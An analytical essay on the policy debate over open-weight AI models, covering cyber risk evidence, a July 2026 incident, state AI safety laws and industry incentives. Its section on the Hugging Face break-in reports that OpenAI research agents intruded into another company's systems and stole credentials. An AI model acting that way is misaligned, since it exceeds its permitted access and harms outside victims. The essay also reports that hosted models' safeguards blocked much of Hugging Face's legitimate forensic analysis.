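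Evidence on biology is more limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. It adds that users who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist cleverly worded requests.

### Attackers with cheap models

By the autumn of 2026, attackers were using open models in practice. The NCSC reported on November 24 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It explained that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell illicit access to developers' paid model interfaces.

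Both sides can cite the NCSC's assessment. It said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. If marginal risk means new kinds of attack, open models added very little. But the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, and more ordinary attacks also cause harm.

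The agency gave no figures and didn't separate open models from resold access, so nobody can tell from its account how many attacks would have happened anyway. Keeping weights private doesn't keep a model away from criminals, because they can get access through resellers. Still, a developer that discovers a reseller can close the reseller's accounts, but it can't cut off access to a downloaded copy.

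The NCSC's account is also evidence against the claim that wide access favours defenders. David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet reliable enough.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and stole credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before anyone knew whose agents they were, described thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI said that an internal research model was mainly responsible. That model was fully closed, since OpenAI had never offered it to the public in any form.

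This example strongly supports Harrison's case, because keeping the weights secret had protected nobody outside the company, and outsiders could study what had happened only with OpenAI's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that three researchers spent at OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI redacted parts of the report. The researchers said that, except where they noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

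An open model then helped the victim. Hugging Face first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder with closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's. Their safeguards blocked much of the work because the records were full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, the open model, on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the records never left its systems. It finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

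Delangue told Forlini that open models had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His company wrote more cautiously in its disclosure that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed developers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance and lifting the blocks for them. That wouldn't help a victim that hadn't signed up or couldn't send its records to another company.

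GLM-5.2 was also the open model that AISI had rated the most capable at hacking. It was useful to Hugging Face because nobody could refuse the request, but that also means an attacker can download it. The break-in is strong evidence against trusting closed labs to contain their own models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should have published the model that did the damage. Anyone could then have used that model for deliberate attacks, and nobody could have shut it down.

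### Does the case hold for more capable models?

In 2023 Delangue called AI models "kind of like glorified auto-completes" and complained that people were worrying about things that might never happen. Three years later a group of AI agents attacked his company. Extinction remains a forecast, but AI-driven hacking is now a present harm, so concern for present harms no longer favours openness as clearly.

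Harrison and colleagues' conclusion was reasonable for the models they were writing about. Vicuna and GPT4All could do little for a criminal that closed models couldn't do better, and researchers gained a lot from having them. Much the same is true today of models well behind the best. Harrison and colleagues' worry about a few companies controlling what people learn is more justified now, because the models can do more.

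The case is weakest for open models close to the frontier. The authors never said how capable a model would have to be before they would hesitate to release it. Sutskever's answer was vague, but it allowed for such a threshold. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. If the gap of 4 to 7 months held, open models would match them between August and November. AISI warns that its results can't be used to predict this, and Kimi K3 was still well short of them in July.

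One could adapt Harrison's argument to such models. Developers would test a model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and publish the weights only after defenders had time to prepare. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend stricter thresholds for open releases than for closed ones. But while defenders prepared, only a few closed companies would have the newest abilities, which is the concentration of power that Harrison wanted openness to prevent.

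## Whether safety regulation protects incumbents

If capable models need testing before release, a government will probably have to require it. Harrison is suspicious of the companies that ask for such requirements. In his February 2025 column, he starts from the investor Charlie Munger's saying that incentives predict outcomes. He then says the large AI companies are "pulling up the ladder behind them" and describes their talk of safety as attempted regulatory capture, an attempt to shape the rules to their own advantage.

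David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, made the same charge against Anthropic in August 2026. He thinks the company uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily obey (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, testers and paperwork however many customers it has. The argument depends on this step, but Harrison mostly leaves it out. He comes closest in his November 2023 column for Contrary Research, where he mentions regulations "that only large organizations can satisfy." If compliance costs $5 million a year, a start-up with $4 million in revenue can't pay for it, while a lab with $500 million in revenue spends 1% of that revenue. Anthropic, whose revenue Kahn puts at an annual rate of $65 billion, would spend less than 0.01%. A large company still gains from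 the rule if enough of its competitors give up.

Harrison wrote the 2023 column in the week of President Biden's executive order on AI and Britain's AI Safety Summit. He quotes the analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that the early winners in AI were warning Washington about the technology but weren't alarmed enough to stop working on it. In the 2025 column, he adds that Amazon, Google and Microsoft favour closed systems because they have put billions into companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and want to sell more computing power. Meta, he writes, favours open models because it wants better products of its own.

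### The internet comparison

In the 2023 column, Harrison says the internet stayed open because established companies lost their political fights "over the course of the 1990s". Internet providers such as AT&T and Verizon wanted to charge tolls, but net neutrality rules made it harder for them to favour the sites that paid most. Protests stopped copyright laws that Disney and Time Warner wanted, and users forced AOL to open its walled garden. He calls this a "near-perfect parallel" with AI, but says the establishment is ahead this time.

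Only the AOL story took place even partly in the 1990s. The big copyright protest came in January 2012, when Wikipedia and thousands of other sites went dark for a day. The Federal Communications Commission adopted its main net neutrality order in 2015 and repealed it in 2017. It brought similar rules back in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Media companies did well in the 1990s. In 1998 Congress extended copyrights by 20 years and, in a separate law, made it illegal to break the digital locks on films and music. Incumbents were therefore also winning in the early years of the internet, so their lead in AI in 2023 was weaker evidence of the outcome than Harrison thought.

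Net neutrality also works against his larger argument, because it was a regulation. A government agency restricted what some of the country's largest companies could do, and small websites benefited. Harrison and colleagues had accepted this possibility in July 2023, when they wrote that regulation can be "an effective counterbalance to the centralization of power". Their example was a weak one, because the seven companies that agreed at a White House meeting to open their systems to public evaluation weren't required to by law.

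### Which companies wanted which laws

The 2023 column calls companies like Microsoft, Google and OpenAI "the most dogmatic lobbyists in favor of regulating AI." OpenAI had proposed licences for "highly capable" models and an international inspection body. But Harrison and colleagues report that the company also toured Europe asking for weaker EU rules. They also say that OpenAI and others spent $94 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2023. That total includes spending by universities and trade associations, and it doesn't show what any of the organisations asked for.

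Since then, legislators have proposed specific duties, and companies have had to take sides:

| Measure | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in September 2024) | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
| California's SB 53 (law since September 2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI, Meta, industry trade groups |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025) | Anthropic; OpenAI by the time of signing | Andreessen Horowitz, industry trade groups |
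| Ten-year federal halt to state AI laws (the Senate removed it in July 2025) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups, as Contrary does. The last measure is a form of federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate for it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

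Anthropic is the only company in the table that fits Harrison's description at all well. Most of the others fought the state laws or tried to weaken them. Their opposition was still self-interested, because all three state measures targeted the largest developers and would have done little to hold back a small competitor.

If companies captured these laws, they did so by weakening them. New York's legislature originally passed a version of RAISE with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After months of industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximum to $1 million. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group with more than $100 million, which campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of RAISE.

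### Good rules with self-interested supporters

Even if Harrison is right about a company's motives, the rule it wants may still be a good one. Economists illustrate this with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they sold more when the shops were shut. Judging such a law requires looking at its effects on drinking, crime and how other people spend their Sundays. The bootleggers' support is a reason to look carefully. In the Paris remark that Harrison quotes with approval, Vice President Vance asked for no more than that.

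Kahn makes a similar point with restaurants. Big chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small cafés do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison makes regulation look a little too good, because a café's compliance costs are small and an AI developer's might not be. Still, it shows that a rule can favour large companies somewhat and be worth having.

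Opponents of regulation have self-interested motives too. Meta had a model to release for free when it fought SB 1047, and venture firms had start-ups to protect. Almost everyone in this debate has a stake in the outcome, so self-interest is not a good reason to dismiss an argument.

### A start-up and a large lab under the new laws

Kahn reports that Amodei responded to Sacks by saying Anthropic tries to support rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. Readers can check this against SB 53 and RAISE.

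Suppose a 20-person start-up fine-tunes an open model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of legal documents. A common estimate is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the job takes about 4.2 × 10^19 operations. SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, about 2.4 million times as many, so the start-up has no duties under it. RAISE puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those don't apply to the start-up either.

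A lab above both thresholds must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and, once RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027, within 72 hours in New York. California also protects whistleblowers at these labs. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest lab covered.

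The fixed-cost argument fails for this start-up because the rules impose no fixed cost on it. The argument has more force for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue and must do much the same work as Anthropic with under 1% of Anthropic's revenue. A young company that trains a very large model before it earns much also has some duties under SB 53, including a short public report on each new model. Harrison could fairly add that legislators may lower the thresholds later, but that is a reason to oppose lowering them.

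### Duties on the original developer

The start-up could still be harmed if the law discouraged someone else from publishing the model it builds on. Harrison doesn't make this argument, though it would support his case better than his argument about fixed costs.

SB 1047 shows how safety regulation could protect incumbents. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from versions other people had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A developer that published its weights would therefore have been responsible for thousands of strangers' changes that it couldn't see or stop, most of which would have earned it nothing. The final bill applied the shutdown requirement only to copies the developer controlled, but the developer would still have been responsible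 for harm from other people's versions.

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, make this case on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz. They quote Ben Brooks, then at Stability AI, who compared tracing a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. They warn of "bans in disguise", such as requiring developers to revoke a user's licence, which open-source developers cannot do. They want the law to punish harmful uses instead, and in most cases to hold the company that sells the final product responsible.

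Ramaswamy and Perault are right about the incentive. A law like SB 1047 would have given closed developers an advantage over open ones of any size, including Meta. But their remedy assumes that the authorities can find whoever misused the model and hold them responsible, which they often can't do when the downloaded copy is in another country. Ramaswamy and Perault also think hostility to open models after 2022 probably discouraged American developers and helped China take the lead, but they don't name a developer that kept a model closed for that reason.

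SB 53 and RAISE mostly avoid this problem because they require large developers to explain and report. Mandatory testing, which Amodei wants for all sufficiently capable models, would be harder on open models. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so it might fail a test that a closed model with the same abilities passes, and failing would amount to a ban. Amodei replied in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic that testing should determine whether open models carry more risk and whether developers can reduce it.

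### DeepSeek, Altman and gpt-oss

In his 2025 column, Harrison argues that DeepSeek exposed OpenAI's incentives. On January 31, 2025, a few days after DeepSeek's R1 model shook the markets, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company would release some model weights. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. Harrison calls this a "shocking admission" and takes it as evidence that OpenAI had used safety to protect its business, and that this stopped working once a competitor offered a good model for free.

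Altman didn't say in his answer that safety had been an excuse. He said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that a new strategy wasn't the company's highest priority. A company with sincere worries about safety might also have changed its mind in January 2025, because withholding a model prevents less harm once anyone can download a similar one.

Harrison was right that competition would push OpenAI toward open models. In August 2025, after a delay for more safety tests, it released gpt-oss in two sizes under a licence that allows almost any commercial use. Its researchers had fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and added little to what other open models could already do. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept it closed.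 Keeping it closed served both safety and profit, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more to OpenAI.

### Harrison's own incentives

Harrison writes that one can "trace a line directly" from each incumbent's view of AI safety to its finances. One can also trace a line from his own support for open models to Contrary's investments. Contrary led the first funding round of Nomic, whose two founders wrote the 2023 report with him. The report praises Nomic's GPT4All and a model from Replit, another Contrary investment, and quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, in support of its argument.

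The report discloses both stakes at the end and marks the companies' names with asterisks. Its disclosure line doesn't mention that Masad and Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, two of its main outside sources, had also invested in Nomic, its co-authors' company. The newsletter version by Harrison and colleagues does. The November 2023 column for Contrary Research cites a letter to President Biden from investors and founders, including Replit's, and carries only a general notice that Contrary's clients may hold positions in the companies it describes.

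By his own test, Harrison favours open models and light regulation because his firm's companies benefit from both. That interest does not refute his argument, just as Amazon's cloud business does not refute Amazon's. But it gives readers reason to check the report's claims about GPT4All and Replit as carefully as Harrison would check OpenAI's claims about safety.

### The July 2026 letter

Harrison's map put the cloud companies on the closed side, but Microsoft was among the 25 companies and organisations that published an open letter on July 24, 2026, urging Washington not to restrict open-weights models. Fortune (2026) described Nvidia and Microsoft as the letter's leaders. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also lists Meta, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and Replit among the original signatories. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his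 first post on X.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were at first missing from the list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that these three would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days, OpenAI shortly after its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had argued in public that open weights discourage investment in the best models. By August 3 the list had more than 270 names, including Amazon but not Anthropic or Contrary.

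By signing the letter, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had sided with Harrison. The letter gives some of the same reasons he does, including lock-in, single points of failure and the value of outside scrutiny. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) attributes the split to how each company makes money, much as Harrison would. Companies that sell chips and other infrastructure gain from every additional model, while labs that sell access to their own models have more to lose.

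But Harrison had used the sale of computing power to explain why the cloud companies wanted closed models, and the same incentive now explains why they support open ones. An incentive that fits both positions is little help in predicting which one a company will take. The signatures may also mean less than they seem to. Signing a letter requires little of a company, most of Google's and OpenAI's models remain closed, and the signatories ask the government to expand access to computing power, which several of them sell.

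### Limits on Chinese models

The letter responded to a possible crackdown on Chinese models after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On July 22, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said sanctions were possible.

Harrison's suspicion fits a ban on these models better than it fits the state safety laws. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that a ban would give a few American companies a "legally protected moat". He also doubts that a ban would work, because existing sanctions tools apply mainly to sales and services, and the law that presidents use for emergency trade restrictions exempts informational materials, which may include a free model file.

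Amodei also opposes a ban, although his company would be among the main beneficiaries. He wrote for Anthropic that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He does want tighter limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, both of which would slow some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. His stated reason is that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for war and repression. Whether that reason is sound is a separate question from what Anthropic would gain.

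A narrower option would be to keep Chinese models out of government contracts. Stout thinks procurement bans, like other limits on transactions and services, would survive in court more easily than a ban on the model files.

Under such a rule, Cursor, a Contrary-backed company that built on a Kimi model, could still use Chinese models for ordinary customers. But a company that also wants government work would have to either maintain a second version of its product on another model or give up the Chinese one. A large company could afford a second version more easily than a start-up.
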